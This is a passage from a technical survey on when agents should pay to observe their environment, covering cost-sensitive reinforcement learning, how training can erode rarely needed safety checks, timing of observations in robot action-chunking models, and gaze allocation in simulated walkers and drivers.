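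The baselines were ordinary Q-learning and Dyna-Q, which also learns from remembered transitions, and both had to pay for an observation at every step. On Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, AMRL-Q ended up taking 18.52 steps and 10.50 observations per episode, while Q-learning took 13.99 of each. In a simulated taxi task, AMRL-Q took 15.30 steps and 12.13 observations, while Q-learning took 14.83 of each. On a chain of 11 states, AMRL-Q stopped observing altogether within 30 episodes.

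In these tests each action always had the same effect, so an agent that had recorded every transition had nothing more to learn from looking. The method was less reliable when the environment was random. On a chain where the two moves sometimes swapped, an agent with a starting value of 0.005 began to rely on its estimates before they were accurate, so it needed more steps and more observations. On a slippery version of Frozen Lake, Bellinger and colleagues raised the starting value to 10, ten times the reward for reaching the goal.

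A high starting value only postpones the problem. Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023), in *Act-Then-Measure*, showed that AMRL-Q always ends up with a policy that never looks. After a skipped look, the update uses the value of the estimated state as though the agent knew it was there. Looking and not looking then appear equally good except that looking has an added cost, c. In effect, the algorithm gives information no value, however uncertain the agent is. Krale and colleagues analyse a version that uses the most likely next state, but drawing a state at random has the same flaw, because the agent still treats a guess as an observation.

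### Learning the environment before deciding when to look

*Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs* (Nam, Fleming and Brunskill, 2021) introduced the name most later papers use for the problem, the *action-contingent noiselessly observable Markov decision process*, or ACNO-MDP. The agent either pays to see the whole state without error or sees nothing. Observing the state doesn't affect how it changes, so the agent can learn what its actions do while it is observing and use that knowledge when it isn't.

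The paper's main algorithm, Observe-then-Plan, explores first and plans afterwards. While exploring, the agent pays for an observation at every step and uses the transitions and rewards it records to estimate a model. A planner for partially observable problems then uses that model to calculate when another observation is worth its cost. Unlike AMRL-Q, the planner maintains a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states, so it can detect when the agent has become too uncertain to act well.

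The method comes with a guarantee. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of episodes in which the agent performs noticeably worse than the best policy is at most of order

S⁵A²H⁵R³/ε³

for S states, A actions, H steps per episode, a maximum reward R and a tolerated shortfall ε. The guarantee is of little practical use in their own medical test, a simulated sepsis patient with 720 states, since 720⁵ is about 2 × 10¹⁴. Nam and colleagues used 1,000 exploratory episodes instead.

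In the sepsis test, the agent could give antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation, and each set of laboratory results it requested reduced its reward by 0.1. Observe-then-Plan achieved an average return of 0.754, compared with 0.593 for a recurrent neural network without knowledge of the problem's structure and 0.492 for an agent that always requested laboratory results. Only Observe-then-Plan exceeded 0.693, the return for keeping the patient alive but still in hospital for all five steps. These averages come from three training runs per method. Nam and colleagues warn that exploring so extensively could be unethical in a real intensive care unit, where exploratory treatments could harm the patient.

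### Act, then measure

Planning over beliefs is slow because the number of possible beliefs is so large. Krale and colleagues make it faster by choosing the control action first and deciding about the look afterwards. When choosing the control action, the agent assumes that from the next step onwards it will know the state. It can then use ordinary values Q(s, a), calculated as if observations were free, and weight them by its current belief:

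Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) · Q(s, a)

Having picked the action with the highest Q(b, a), the agent predicts the belief b′ that will follow and calculates the *measuring value*,

MV = γ Σₛ b′(s) · [value of the best action in s − value in s of the action it would choose without looking] − c

The agent looks if MV, the value of information from the re-check rule minus the cost of looking, is at least zero. Krale and colleagues prove that an agent with an accurate model loses at most Σₜ γᵗc, the cost of looking at every step, compared with the best policy.

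The assumption can mislead the agent because it leaves the cost of future observations out of the choice of action. In the paper's example, one action leads to a state where the agent never needs to observe. The other leads to one of two states that give slightly more reward, but only if the agent knows which of the two it is in. An agent using the heuristic chooses the second action for its slightly higher reward, then has to pay for an observation at every step. Its loss equals the bound.

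A smaller version of the same error makes the agent too cautious in the storage example. At 14:20, if a mistaken deletion would lose 20, deleting volume 7 immediately is worth about 9.4. The heuristic gives waiting one step a value of about 9.8, because its calculation treats the state as known after that step without subtracting anything for looking. The agent therefore waits, but looking subtracts 1, so it can expect only 8.8.

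Krale and colleagues tested two learning versions, ATMQ and Dyna-ATMQ, in an environment where the value of looking is easy to calculate. An action takes the agent to a good state with probability 0.8 and otherwise to a bad one. The agent receives a reward of 1 for finishing in the good state and 0 for finishing in the bad one, but it can go back and try again without penalty. Without looking, its average return is 0.8. If it looks after each attempt until it finds the good state, it needs 1.25 looks on average and its average return is 1 − 1.25c, where c is the penalty per look. Looking therefore gives a higher return when c is below 0.16. The table shows the average return after training, with the number of looks per episode in brackets.

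| Price of a look | Best possible | Dyna-ATMQ | ATMQ | Observe-then-Plan | AMRL-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.93 (1.34) | 0.94 (1.30) | 0.94 (1.18) | 0.82 (0) |
| 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.86 (1.14) | 0.76 (0.50) | 0.81 (0) | 0.80 (0) |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.82 (0.16) | 0.78 (0.11) | 0.79 (0) | 0.78 (0) |

Some averages exceed the best possible value because they come from a limited number of episodes. At a price of 0.10, Observe-then-Plan never looked, although looking would have given a higher return, and ATMQ looked less than half as often as it should have. Krale and colleagues found that all the methods stopped looking before the price reached the break-even point. They suggest that small errors in the learned values may be responsible, since the difference in return is small near that point.

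On a small Frozen Lake where each move carries the agent one or two cells at random, ATMQ earned 0.75 with 2.65 observations per episode. AMRL-Q and Observe-then-Plan earned about 0.4 and made no observations. When the ice was fully slippery, no method earned more than 0.04.

### Choosing how long to act unobserved

These algorithms store their values in tables, which works only when there are few states. *Balancing Information with Observation Costs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bellinger, Drozdyuk and colleagues, 2021) adapts standard neural-network methods. When the agent skips a look, it receives the last observed state again, with a flag marking it as stale. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps, it looked at every step when doing so didn't reduce its reward. When each look reduced the reward by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, it looked at every other step and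 still kept the pole upright. At 0.3, its best total reward was about 170, against 140 for an equally skilled agent that always looked.

The alternating pattern was the same at all three observation penalties. The agent could remember only one old observation and not how many steps had passed since, so it could not safely skip two looks in a row. Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn addressed this in *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) with the Deep Dynamic Multi-Step Observationless Agent (DMSOA). One network chooses a control action, and a second chooses k, the number of times to repeat it. The agent looks only after the last repetition. Hansen and Cohen's agent made nearly the same choice thirty years earlier, but it computed its policy from known probabilities.

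The baseline, OSMBOA, decides at every step whether to look, as the 2021 agent does. Across 20 training runs per environment, DMSOA kept the pole up longer in CartPole and landed a simulated spacecraft successfully more often. It also looked less often in both. For every step with a look, DMSOA took 1.27 steps without one on CartPole and 1.56 on the lander, while OSMBOA took 0.37 and 0.33. On Acrobot, a two-part arm that the agent must swing above a line, OSMBOA skipped more looks but took longer to reach the line.

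OSMBOA also often stopped observing for the rest of an episode once it reached a state from which it predicted success. When the prediction was wrong, it took much longer to swing up the arm, risked crashing the spacecraft and usually lost the point in the video game Pong. DMSOA cannot stop observing in this way because it must observe again within a fixed number of steps.

The rewards may have encouraged the habit. In the 2023 tests, the agent received a bonus instead of the ordinary reward on each step without a look, and the bonus was usually slightly larger. On the lander, OSMBOA flew worse than DMSOA but earned a slightly higher costed return because it took longer to land.

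### Successors since 2025

Recent work has mostly broadened the theory. *MDPs with a State Sensing Cost* (2025) returns to planning with known probabilities and traces the formulation to Hansen's 1994 paper. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) considers measurements that do harm later, which a single penalty c deducted when the agent looks does not capture.

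Ryabchenko and Mou, in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, give each action its own probability β(a) of revealing the state. Paid observation is the special case in which every action comes in two versions, a free one that never reveals the state (β = 0) and one that costs c and always does (β = 1). After each observation, their agent commits to a sequence of actions to follow until the next observation. In small simulations, sparse observations led to longer commitments and faster exploration when the agent had to push steadily against a current, while frequent observations helped when it had to keep correcting its position near the middle of a river.

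They also bound the *regret*, the total return lost compared with the best policy. If rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, regret over K episodes grows no faster than about √(K·d³/(1 − γ)³). The average loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, but this can take a very long time if the best policy's advantage depends on a rare event.

### How training can remove a useful check

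AMRL-Q stops observing because of a flaw in its update rule, but a sound algorithm may also stop too early. Checking incurs a penalty in every episode, while the hazard it guards against may appear in very few. An agent that learns only from the outcomes it has sampled may therefore stop checking before it ever encounters the hazard.

Suppose the storage agent faces one deletion per episode. The hazard is present in 1 episode in 10,000, a mistaken deletion loses 1,000 and a check costs 0.05. Over 10,000 episodes, checking costs 500 and prevents an average loss of 1,000, so the agent should always check. But the probability that a training run of 1,000 episodes contains no hazard is

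0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

In those runs, deleting without a check gave 0.05 more reward every time, so an agent that drops the check has learned correctly from its data. Longer training helps, but 37% of runs of 10,000 episodes still contain no hazard, as do 5% of runs of 30,000.

Meeting the hazard once may not be enough to keep an agent checking, either. Suppose a Q-learning agent moves each value a tenth of the way towards every new result, and picks a random option in a tenth of episodes. If a safe deletion earns 10, one disaster lowers the value of deleting unchecked by about 100, and the agent starts checking. Its random choices still lead it to delete without a check in about 5% of episodes, nearly always safely. After 73 of these safe deletions, the value is within 0.05 of its old level, and the agent goes back to deleting unchecked. This takes about 1,500 episodes, while the next disaster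 is on average more than 10,000 episodes away.

Hansen and colleagues' convergence proof shows that this cannot go on forever if the agent keeps exploring and lowers its learning rate as the proof requires, but it can last a very long time. To show that unchecked deletion loses more than 0.05 per episode, with a margin of two standard errors, an agent needs about 160,000 unchecked deletions, of which about 16 destroy a database. Ryabchenko and Mou's bound is even weaker. When rewards are scaled to their range of 0 to 1, the net benefit of checking is about 0.00005 per episode, and the bound falls below that only after about 400 million episodes, even with every other factor set to 1. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, so an agent may learn much sooner.

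The argument also requires a penalty for checking during training. The CartPole agent that faced no penalty for observing did so at every step, and only the penalized agents learned to skip observations. If read-only calls carry no penalty, an agent has little reason to learn to stop making them, though a limit on time or steps can act as an implicit penalty.

The experiments show parts of this process but don't test the whole argument. Agents stop looking when looking would still be worthwhile, as in the table above, and OSMBOA's habit of skipping observations lowered its score and led to fewer landings. But the bad state in the test by Krale and colleagues appears 20% of the time, and none of the tests of AMRL-Q, Observe-then-Plan, Dyna-ATMQ or DMSOA isolates a hazard anywhere near as rare as 1 in 10,000.

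### Keeping checks that rarely pay

In a simulator, a designer can make the hazard more common by putting it in one training episode in ten. The agent will soon learn to check, but it will also overestimate the danger, and would accept a loss of up to 100 to make a check that is worth 0.1. The designer can correct this by giving each hazardous episode a weight of one thousandth when the agent estimates its average loss. This weight is the hazard's real frequency divided by its frequency in training (0.0001/0.1). The agent then needs about 144 unchecked deletions to reach the precision that previously took 160,000. This works only for hazards that the designer has thought of, and the designer needs a reasonable estimate of how often they occur outside the simulator.

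An agent that learns a model of how its environment changes, as in Observe-then-Plan, can use its checks to estimate how often a hazard occurs without incurring the loss. If the designer supplies the size of the loss, a planner can then calculate the value of a check. But Observe-then-Plan estimates probabilities from raw counts, so it assigns zero probability to a hazard that has never appeared. In 90% of runs of 1,000 episodes, the planner would therefore calculate that checking has no value.

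Dyna-ATMQ avoids this by starting each count at a small fraction instead of zero. With two possible states, the fraction is one half, so after n clear checks the estimated probability of the hazard is 0.5/(n + 1). After 1,000 clear checks, the expected loss is still about 0.5, ten times the penalty for checking, and the agent would stop checking only after about 10,000 clear checks. The designer would still have to supply the loss, because Dyna-ATMQ assigns a reward of zero to anything it hasn't tried.

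A designer can require the agent to keep checking until the evidence shows that skipping is safe. In the example, skipping is worthwhile if the hazard's probability is below 0.05/1,000, or 1 in 20,000. After n episodes without the hazard, a 95% upper limit on that probability is about 3/n, so the agent would have to keep checking for about 60,000 clear episodes. If the hazard's real frequency is 1 in 10,000, the chance of a clear run that long is about 0.25%. If the hazard doesn't exist, the agent spends 3,000 on unnecessary checks before it may stop.

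The limit must be based on the possibilities the agent has not yet ruled out. If the designer only requires observed losses to stay below some rate, an agent that never checks will appear to comply in 90% of the 1,000-episode runs, because it will have had no losses in them. Krale and colleagues and Ryabchenko and Mou both suggest constraints as future work, but theirs would limit the use of observations, which could remove checks rather than protect them.

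*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves bounds for an agent that can ask for help while it learns. Ignoring slower-growing factors, its regret and its number of requests over T steps both grow no faster than T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the dimension of the state space. With n = 1, an agent that runs 10,000 times as long may need 1,000 times as many requests, so it asks less often over time. Such an agent can learn about an irreversible mistake without making it, but only if the helper recognises the hazard.

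## How long a robot acts between observations

Many robots act on old observations because their controllers are too slow to use every camera image, whereas the agents in the previous section skipped observations to avoid a penalty. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, cite a VLA that takes 321 milliseconds per prediction even after optimisation for speed. Their own robots need a new command every 20 milliseconds.

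The usual solution is *action chunking*. From one observation oₜ, the model predicts a sequence of actions, or chunk,

Aₜ = (aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊H₋₁)

and the robot executes some or all of them before it uses a new observation. H is the *prediction horizon*. The *execution horizon* s is the number of actions the robot takes from each chunk, and the *inference delay* d is the number of control steps that pass while the model computes. The cameras usually keep running throughout, so a new look means running the model on a new image.

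### What a chunk gains and what it costs

Chunks give a slow model time to compute and keep the robot's movements consistent. People who demonstrate a task for a robot use different strategies, such as reaching around an obstacle on the left or right. A robot that makes a new prediction at every step may switch between the two and make no progress.

Consistency matters less when the environment is unpredictable. Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Decoding*, showed this with a simulated demonstrator that walks along a line of 11 positions and pauses in the middle. When no steps failed, a learner that executed ten actions per observation reproduced the pauses exactly. When 20% of forward steps failed at random, executing five actions per observation worked best. At 40%, observing before every action worked best.

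The drawback of a chunk is that its later actions are based on an old observation. Suppose a robot carries out 50 actions a second in chunks of 50, and its model takes 0.2 seconds to compute a chunk. If the robot takes an image, waits for the model and then executes the whole chunk, the last action is based on an image about 1.2 seconds old. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 1.7 metres in that time, so somebody who was well clear of the arm in the image may be next to it by the last action.

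The robot can reduce this age by executing fewer actions per chunk and computing the next chunk while it moves. Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Leave No Observation Behind*, calculate that each action is then based on an observation between d and d + s steps old. With a delay (d) of 10 steps and an execution horizon (s) of 25, the oldest observation is 0.7 seconds old, and the person has walked about 1 metre. But if the model can compute only one chunk at a time, s cannot be smaller than d without making the robot wait. The last action of each chunk is therefore based on an observation at least 2d steps old, which here is 0.4 seconds, or 56 centimetres of walking. Reducing this age further requires a faster model or a different method.

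### Executing fewer actions without losing consistency

*VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) reports that success typically rises and then falls as the execution horizon grows. Liu and colleagues tested both extremes of the horizon on Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. They added random errors to the robot's movements and measured the percentage of successful runs.

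| Method | No added errors | Error level 1.0 | Error level 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several actions per observation | 64.0 | 26.9 | 13.0 |
| New observation before every action | 48.9 | 38.3 | 29.5 |
| New observation before every action, with bidirectional decoding | 54.4 | 45.3 | 31.7 |

Bidirectional decoding, the method in the last row, tries to keep the robot's plan consistent while it observes at every step. It generates a batch of candidate chunks, 16 in the main tests, and scores each against the chunk it chose one step earlier:

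L = Σ ρ^τ ‖new action for step τ − old action for step τ‖

The weight ρ^τ makes disagreements about the distant future count for less. A second score favours candidates that resemble the output of a well-trained policy and differ from that of a poorly trained one. The robot executes the first action of the chunk with the best total score.

When a real robot arm had to grasp a cup that someone was pulling along on a string, the method succeeded at least twice as often as the alternatives, in 20 attempts each. It also helped across seven simulated tasks. However, generating so many candidates takes time. When Black and colleagues applied the full method to a large VLA called π0.5, each prediction took 223 milliseconds instead of 76. This delay can offset much of the gain in reaction speed from observing more often.

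### Real-time chunking

Black and colleagues proposed *real-time chunking*, which computes the next chunk while the robot is still executing the current one. But the two chunks may follow different plans. If the old chunk takes the arm above an obstacle and the new one takes it below, switching between them produces a violent jerk.

The method treats this as a problem of filling in missing parts, like restoring a damaged photograph. It applies to models that generate a chunk by starting from random noise and refining it over several rounds:

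1. The software estimates the delay d from recent predictions, using the longest one to be safe.
2. It freezes the first d actions of the new chunk at the values in the old chunk, because the robot will have executed them before the new chunk is ready.
3. In each round of refinement, it pulls the remaining overlapping actions towards the old chunk, with a strength that declines for later actions.
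4. The model generates the final s actions freely, since the old chunk does not reach that far.

In the tests on real robots, H was 50, s was 25 and d was about 6. The pull had its full weight of 1 on the first six actions, then fell to about 0.88 on the seventh, 0.19 on the sixteenth and almost nothing on the twenty-fifth. The new observation therefore has little influence on the next few movements and more on later ones.

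Black and colleagues tested robots on six two-armed tasks, including folding shirts, plugging in network cables and lighting a candle with a match. They ran each method ten times per task, with the ordinary delay and, where the robot could still operate, with 100 or 200 milliseconds added. Real-time chunking completed as much work per unit of time with the added delays as without them. Robots that paused to compute between chunks slowed steadily as the delay grew. Averaging overlapping chunks, an older way of smoothing them, made the robot shake so badly at both added delays that its protective stop triggered.

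These results show that the robot can move smoothly despite a long delay, but it still acts on old observations. With 200 milliseconds of added delay, d is about 16, and the robot's actions rely on observations up to about 0.8 seconds old. The frozen actions cannot respond to anything that happens while the model computes.

Several successors to real-time chunking reduce the computing time it adds. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a version that simulates delays during training so that the model learns to continue from actions already under way. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) also moves the adjustment into training. *VLASH* (2025) makes the model account for the state the robot will be in when the chunk begins, and *FutureRTC* (2026) also predicts the later camera observation. Prediction can work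 well for the robot's own movements, which follow from commands it has already issued, but it cannot reveal a person who enters the room after the last image.

### Correcting or interrupting a chunk

Sendai and colleagues use newer observations without waiting for the large model. At every control step, a small network receives the latest image, the planned action and its position in the chunk, and outputs a correction:

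executed action = planned action + correction

The small network is trained on the same human demonstrations as the main model, and learns to predict the difference between the person's actions and the main model's planned actions. In the robot-arm tests, the small network has 32 million parameters and the main model has 450 million.

On LIBERO Spatial, a set of ten simulated tasks with household objects, the correction raised success from 64.4% to 84.2% with an execution horizon of 40 and a delay of 10 steps. It also raised success from 81.8% to 89.2% with a horizon of 10 and no delay, so some of the benefit may come from adding a second trained network, regardless of the observation's age. On 12 fast-moving simulated tasks that involve throwing, catching and balancing, the correction beat real-time chunking by 23 percentage points under delay. *RAVEL* (2026) has a similar design, in which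 a light image encoder feeds the current view to the part of the model that generates actions, while the slower part works from an older view.

Another approach is to interrupt the chunk when the scene changes. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) compares the visual change the robot observes with the change it predicted, and abandons the remaining actions if the two differ too much. In *React When You Need To*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) train a detector to compare the current image with the image the model used to plan the current chunk. The detector learns to predict how far the model's planned actions differ from those a human demonstrator took, so it should respond only to scene changes that affect what the robot ought to do.

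Wu and colleagues' robot carries out 30 actions a second in chunks of 50, and computing a chunk takes five steps. Without the detector, the robot would take about 1.7 seconds to react to a hand that entered its path just after an observation. The detector runs up to 15 times a second and must exceed its threshold twice in a row, so the robot could respond in about 0.3 seconds.

They tested it by repeatedly putting a hand in the robot's path and by moving a plate away as the robot tried to place an object on it. Success averaged 95% across these trials and others with a stationary obstacle, 55 percentage points above the best competing method. For each task, the detector had learned from 160 demonstrations in which the scene changed, so the result does not show how it would respond to an unfamiliar kind of hazard.

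### Varying the length of a chunk

A robot can also choose a different execution horizon for each chunk. *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) generates several candidate chunks and stops earlier when they differ more, but never before a minimum set by the designer. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) estimates the uncertainty from a single chunk, which is faster. *PACE* (2026) has the robot observe again at transitions between phases of movement. In one example, its horizons ranged from 14 steps near a slow transition to 37 during an approach.

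Disagreement between actions can be a poor guide to danger, because two different movements may both succeed while two nearly identical ones may end differently. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Commit While Futures Agree*, therefore use a second model to predict what the scene will look like after each of three candidate chunks. At each future step k they calculate

Uₖ = disagreement between the predicted scenes / total predicted change in the scene

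and end the chunk where U begins to rise faster. If there is no clear bend, the robot executes the longest chunk allowed.

With π0.5 on 24 simulated tasks, this raised success from 88.1% to 93.5%. But always executing eight actions instead of the usual five achieved 92.9%, though in half as many trials, so most of the gain could have come from a better fixed setting. On a real robot, average success rose from 67% to 72% over 100 trials per method, a difference small enough to be chance. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) reports no benefit. Its uncertainty-based horizon succeeded in 61 of 200 trials, about as often as a fixed horizon of eight and less often than a horizon covering nearly the whole chunk.

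The timing of observations can matter even when their number stays the same. *Continue or Replan?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the execution horizon at 50 steps but varied the length of the first chunk, which shifted every later observation. Across 50 simulated tasks, average success was 93.65% with the best timing for each task and 82.50% with the worst. Picking the best and worst timings after the trials exaggerates the difference, since some of it will be luck. In one shoe-placing run, though, the robot closed its gripper by the wrong amount when it made no observation before the grasp, and succeeded when it made one.

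Xu and colleagues then trained a small network to choose the timing. It makes a series of decisions about whether to continue the chunk. With pᵢ as the probability of continuing at decision i, the probability of stopping at the k-th possible horizon is

p₁ · p₂ · … · pₖ₋₁ · (1 − pₖ)

In simulation, the possible horizons ranged from 15 to 50 steps in increments of 5. Average success rose from 89.88% to 93.94%, while the robot ran its main model 5.61 times per task instead of 5.38. On a real robot, success rose from 74% to 92% at picking up a slippery bottle and from 44% to 84% at hanging a mug on a rack. The robot made very few extra observations, which suggests that success improved because of when it observed.

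### Before a step that cannot be undone

In the examples that Xu and colleagues show, the robot often takes a new observation just before it grasps, places or hangs an object. The re-check rule recommends similar behaviour before an irreversible action, but this robot looks again because its network learned that these moments require precision. Whether an action requires precision doesn't determine whether it can be undone. A robot that misses when plugging in a cable can usually try again, while dropping a parcel down a wide chute requires very little precision and may be impossible to undo.

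The training reward contains nothing to distinguish these cases. It is zero for a failed trial, and for a successful one it is

1 + 0.7 · max(η, 0) + 0.3 · min(η, 0), where η = tanh(ln(C_fixed/C))

C is the number of times the robot ran its main model, and C_fixed is the number for a robot with a fixed schedule. If C_fixed is five, a sixth run lowers the reward for success to about 0.95. An extra look must therefore raise the chance of success by about 6% of its current value to avoid lowering the average reward. A look that prevents one failure in 100 lowers the average reward, whether the failure would have left a mug on the table or smashed it on the floor.

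Rare failures count for even less, as they did when the storage agent was learning. The method compares trials in groups of eight, so if one trial in 100 fails, about 92% of the groups contain no failure. In those groups, the robot gets the most credit for running its model least often. *PolicyTrim* (2026) goes further and explicitly rewards successful robots for acting longer without a new observation.

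None of the other methods described here measures irreversibility either. They respond to disagreement, visible change or the phase of a movement. In two example runs in *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (2026), the robot looked more often while retrying a grasp it had missed. Looking more often after a mistake helps when the robot can try again, but it comes too late to prevent an irreversible one.

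More often, the designer fixes the schedule. *Dynamic Execution Commitment of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes it as typical to fix the horizon in advance for each task. Real-time chunking also uses a minimum horizon set by the user, and lengthens it only if the computing delay exceeds it. Lighting the candle was the only one of the six real-world tasks used to test real-time chunking that allowed no second attempt. The method scored much higher on that task than one that paused between chunks, but it did not schedule an extra observation before the robot struck the match.

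When robots do check before a risky step, their designers have usually written the check. In *Learning to Compose* (2026), the software blocks the robot from carrying an object away until it has verified the object's identity and the grip, and confirmed that the object has risen at least 5 centimetres. A model's statement that the object is the right one is not enough. Designers can also put checks in a prompt, but a prompt can't block a movement, so it works only if the model follows it. The prompt in *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026) tells the model to verify that a surface or another hand supports the whole object before releasing it, then to look again before withdrawing.

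*Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026) adds a verify-then-act step to a robot that pours liquids. The same mechanism also worked in nine of ten trials on a task of putting fruit in a bowl. In the tenth, the system misjudged the position of an object near the edge of the camera's view, and the arm hit something while reaching to grasp. A second image from the same camera could well have led to the same error.

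## How trained agents divide their looking among several tasks

A robot that looks at a bottle again before grasping it loses a little time. Many agents also miss new information about their other tasks, because they have several things to watch and only one sensor. A driver who reads a navigation screen for a second learns nothing new about the road during that second. A storage agent that manages twenty volumes and makes one read-only call at a time has a similar problem.

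While an agent with one sensor and several tasks observes one task, its observations of the others get older and its beliefs about them become less certain. The main drawback of a look is then that the agent can't use it on another task. Under the re-check rule, an agent looks when the value of information V exceeds a fixed penalty c. Here, c is in effect the V of the best alternative look, so the agent should look wherever V is largest.

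Divided attention is about what the agent observes next. The word "attention" also names an operation inside neural networks, including language models, that gives some parts of the input more weight than others in computing the output. This operation works only on input the network already has.

Much of the research on this problem began with the human eye. Hessels, Nuthmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1* that people see fine detail only through the fovea, a small part of the retina, so they move their eyes several times a second to bring new things into sharp view. A *fixation* is a period in which the eye stays almost still. Researchers can record fixations and compare them with a simulated agent's glances.

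### A walker with three tasks

*Eye Movements for Reward Maximization* (Sprague and Ballard, 2003) describes a simulated person who walks along a virtual sidewalk at 1.3 metres per second. Every 300 milliseconds the walker turns 15 degrees left or right, or continues straight. It has to stay on the sidewalk, avoid obstacles and pick up litter. It earns 1 unit of reward for each step on the sidewalk, 4 for each step without a collision and 2 for each piece of litter.

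The walker learns each task separately through reinforcement learning, with full information about whatever that task requires. For obstacle avoidance, this is the distance and angle to the nearest obstacle. Learning produces a set of values Qᵢ(sᵢ, a) for each task i, and the walker chooses a direction by adding them up:

Q(s, a) ≈ Σᵢ Qᵢ(sᵢ, a)

Sprague and Ballard then allowed the walker a new observation for only one task at each step. For the other two, the walker relied on a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The filter carries the last estimate forward and widens its margin of error as time passes. The walker took the action with the highest expected total value given these uncertain estimates.

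To decide which task gets the next look, the walker calculates for each task b

loss_b = E[ maxₐ ( Q_b(s_b, a) + Σ Q̄ᵢ(a) ) ] − Σ Q̄ᵢ(a*)

Here Q̄ᵢ(a) is the expected value of action a for task i under the current uncertainty. The first sum covers every task except b, and the second covers all tasks. The first term is the return the walker would expect if it knew the state of task b before acting but remained uncertain about the others. The second term is its expected return if it acts without looking. The difference is the expected loss from leaving task b unobserved, and the walker looks at the task with the largest expected loss.

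This is the value of information V again, calculated for one task at a time. Uncertainty about where a distant obstacle is does not by itself make the walker look at it, because the same action may be best for every likely position. In a sample run, the walker looks at an obstacle when it gets close, then switches to the sidewalk and the litter after passing it.

The agents that lost reward for each observation learned when to look from the rewards that followed, but the walker learns only how to act and calculates the value of each look from what it has learned. Sprague and Ballard chose this approach because a look doesn't change the environment and helps only through later actions, which makes it hard to fit into ordinary reinforcement learning. However, the walker always knew the state during training, so the values are only approximate when it doesn't.

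Sprague and Ballard compared the rule with random looking and with a round robin, which gives each task a look in turn. They ran 500 trials of 20 seconds for each method and condition. The rule earned 0.034 units more per step than the round robin. The possible range was narrow. A walker that moved at random earned 4.06 per step, and one that could observe all three tasks at every step earned 5.037. Over an hour of walking, the gain is worth about as much as avoiding 100 collisions.

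The rule's advantage shrank when Sprague and Ballard randomly blocked a third of the looks and was smallest when they blocked two-thirds, even though a good choice should matter most when looks are scarcest. They suggest that the learned values become less accurate as the walker sees less.

The rewards also determine what counts as a good choice. A one-step collision loses 4 units, as much as missing two pieces of litter, so the walker should accept a collision if that lets it collect three pieces. This is harmless in a simulation, but a robot with the same rewards would look for obstacles much too rarely.

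### Do people look where they have the most to lose?

Sprague, Ballard and Robinson, in *Modeling Embodied Visual Behaviors* (2007), put six people in the simulated walker's virtual street, wearing headsets that tracked their eyes. More than 95% of their fixations fell on something relevant to one of their tasks. On the first stretch of sidewalk, three participants divided their fixations among obstacles, sidewalk and litter in roughly the same proportions as the walker did.

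This is weak support for the rule. Sprague and colleagues chose the walker's relative rewards to match the human data, although they used only coarse values. They also acknowledge that a simpler habit, such as looking at the nearest object, could explain the same fixations. The participants looked at the sidewalk less than the walker did, possibly because a look at litter on the sidewalk also shows where the sidewalk is. The walker cannot use one look for two tasks, so it underestimates the value of looks that would inform both.

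Domínguez-Zamora, Gunn and Marigold (2018) later tested more directly whether uncertainty and importance work together. In *Adaptive Gaze Strategies to Reduce Environmental Uncertainty During a Sequential Visuomotor Behaviour*, they asked 12 adults to walk across a dim laboratory and step on three patches of light. The centres of blurrier patches were harder to locate. When participants had to step on the exact centre, they looked at the blurriest patches 41.6% longer than at the sharpest ones. When they could step on any part of the patch, the difference was 19.3%.

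The expected-loss rule predicts this pattern, because uncertainty about the centre matters more when a poor step counts as a failure. But the researchers varied importance only through their instructions. A misplaced foot had no serious consequence, so the experiment doesn't show whether people look often enough at a danger that is very unlikely but very severe.

### Priority and uncertainty at the wheel

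Calculating an expected loss requires a full set of learned values for each task. Johnson, Sullivan and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting human visuomotor behaviour in a driving task*, replaced these values with two numbers. Their simulated driver must follow a leading car, maintain a set speed and stay in its lane. Fixed formulas control the car, so this driver is not a learned agent, but a learned agent could use the same rule for looking.

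The first number is a task's noise, which controls how quickly its uncertainty σ grows while the driver looks elsewhere. The other is its priority ρ, which acts as a soft threshold for that uncertainty. A small ρ means a high priority, because the task then needs less uncertainty to attract a look. Every 300 milliseconds, the driver selects task i with probability

P(i) = exp(σᵢ − ρᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(σⱼ − ρⱼ)

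This formula is called a softmax, and Johnson and colleagues call the design a soft barrier model. Suppose the leading car has an uncertainty of 2 and a ρ of 0.5, the speed has an uncertainty of 3 and a ρ of 2.5, and the lane has a value of 1 for both. The driver then has a 63% chance of looking at the leading car, a 23% chance of looking at the speedometer and a 14% chance of looking at the lane. The speed is the most uncertain, but the leading car gets the most looks because its lower ρ gives it higher priority.

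Johnson and colleagues compared the simulated driver with people in a driving simulator. Participants had to follow a car while keeping to a speed slower than that car's, so they could not do both perfectly. The instructions emphasised one task or the other, and in some runs the simulator added random variation to the participant's speed. This variation made people look at the speedometer more, but only when the instructions emphasised speed. The simulated driver showed a similar pattern.

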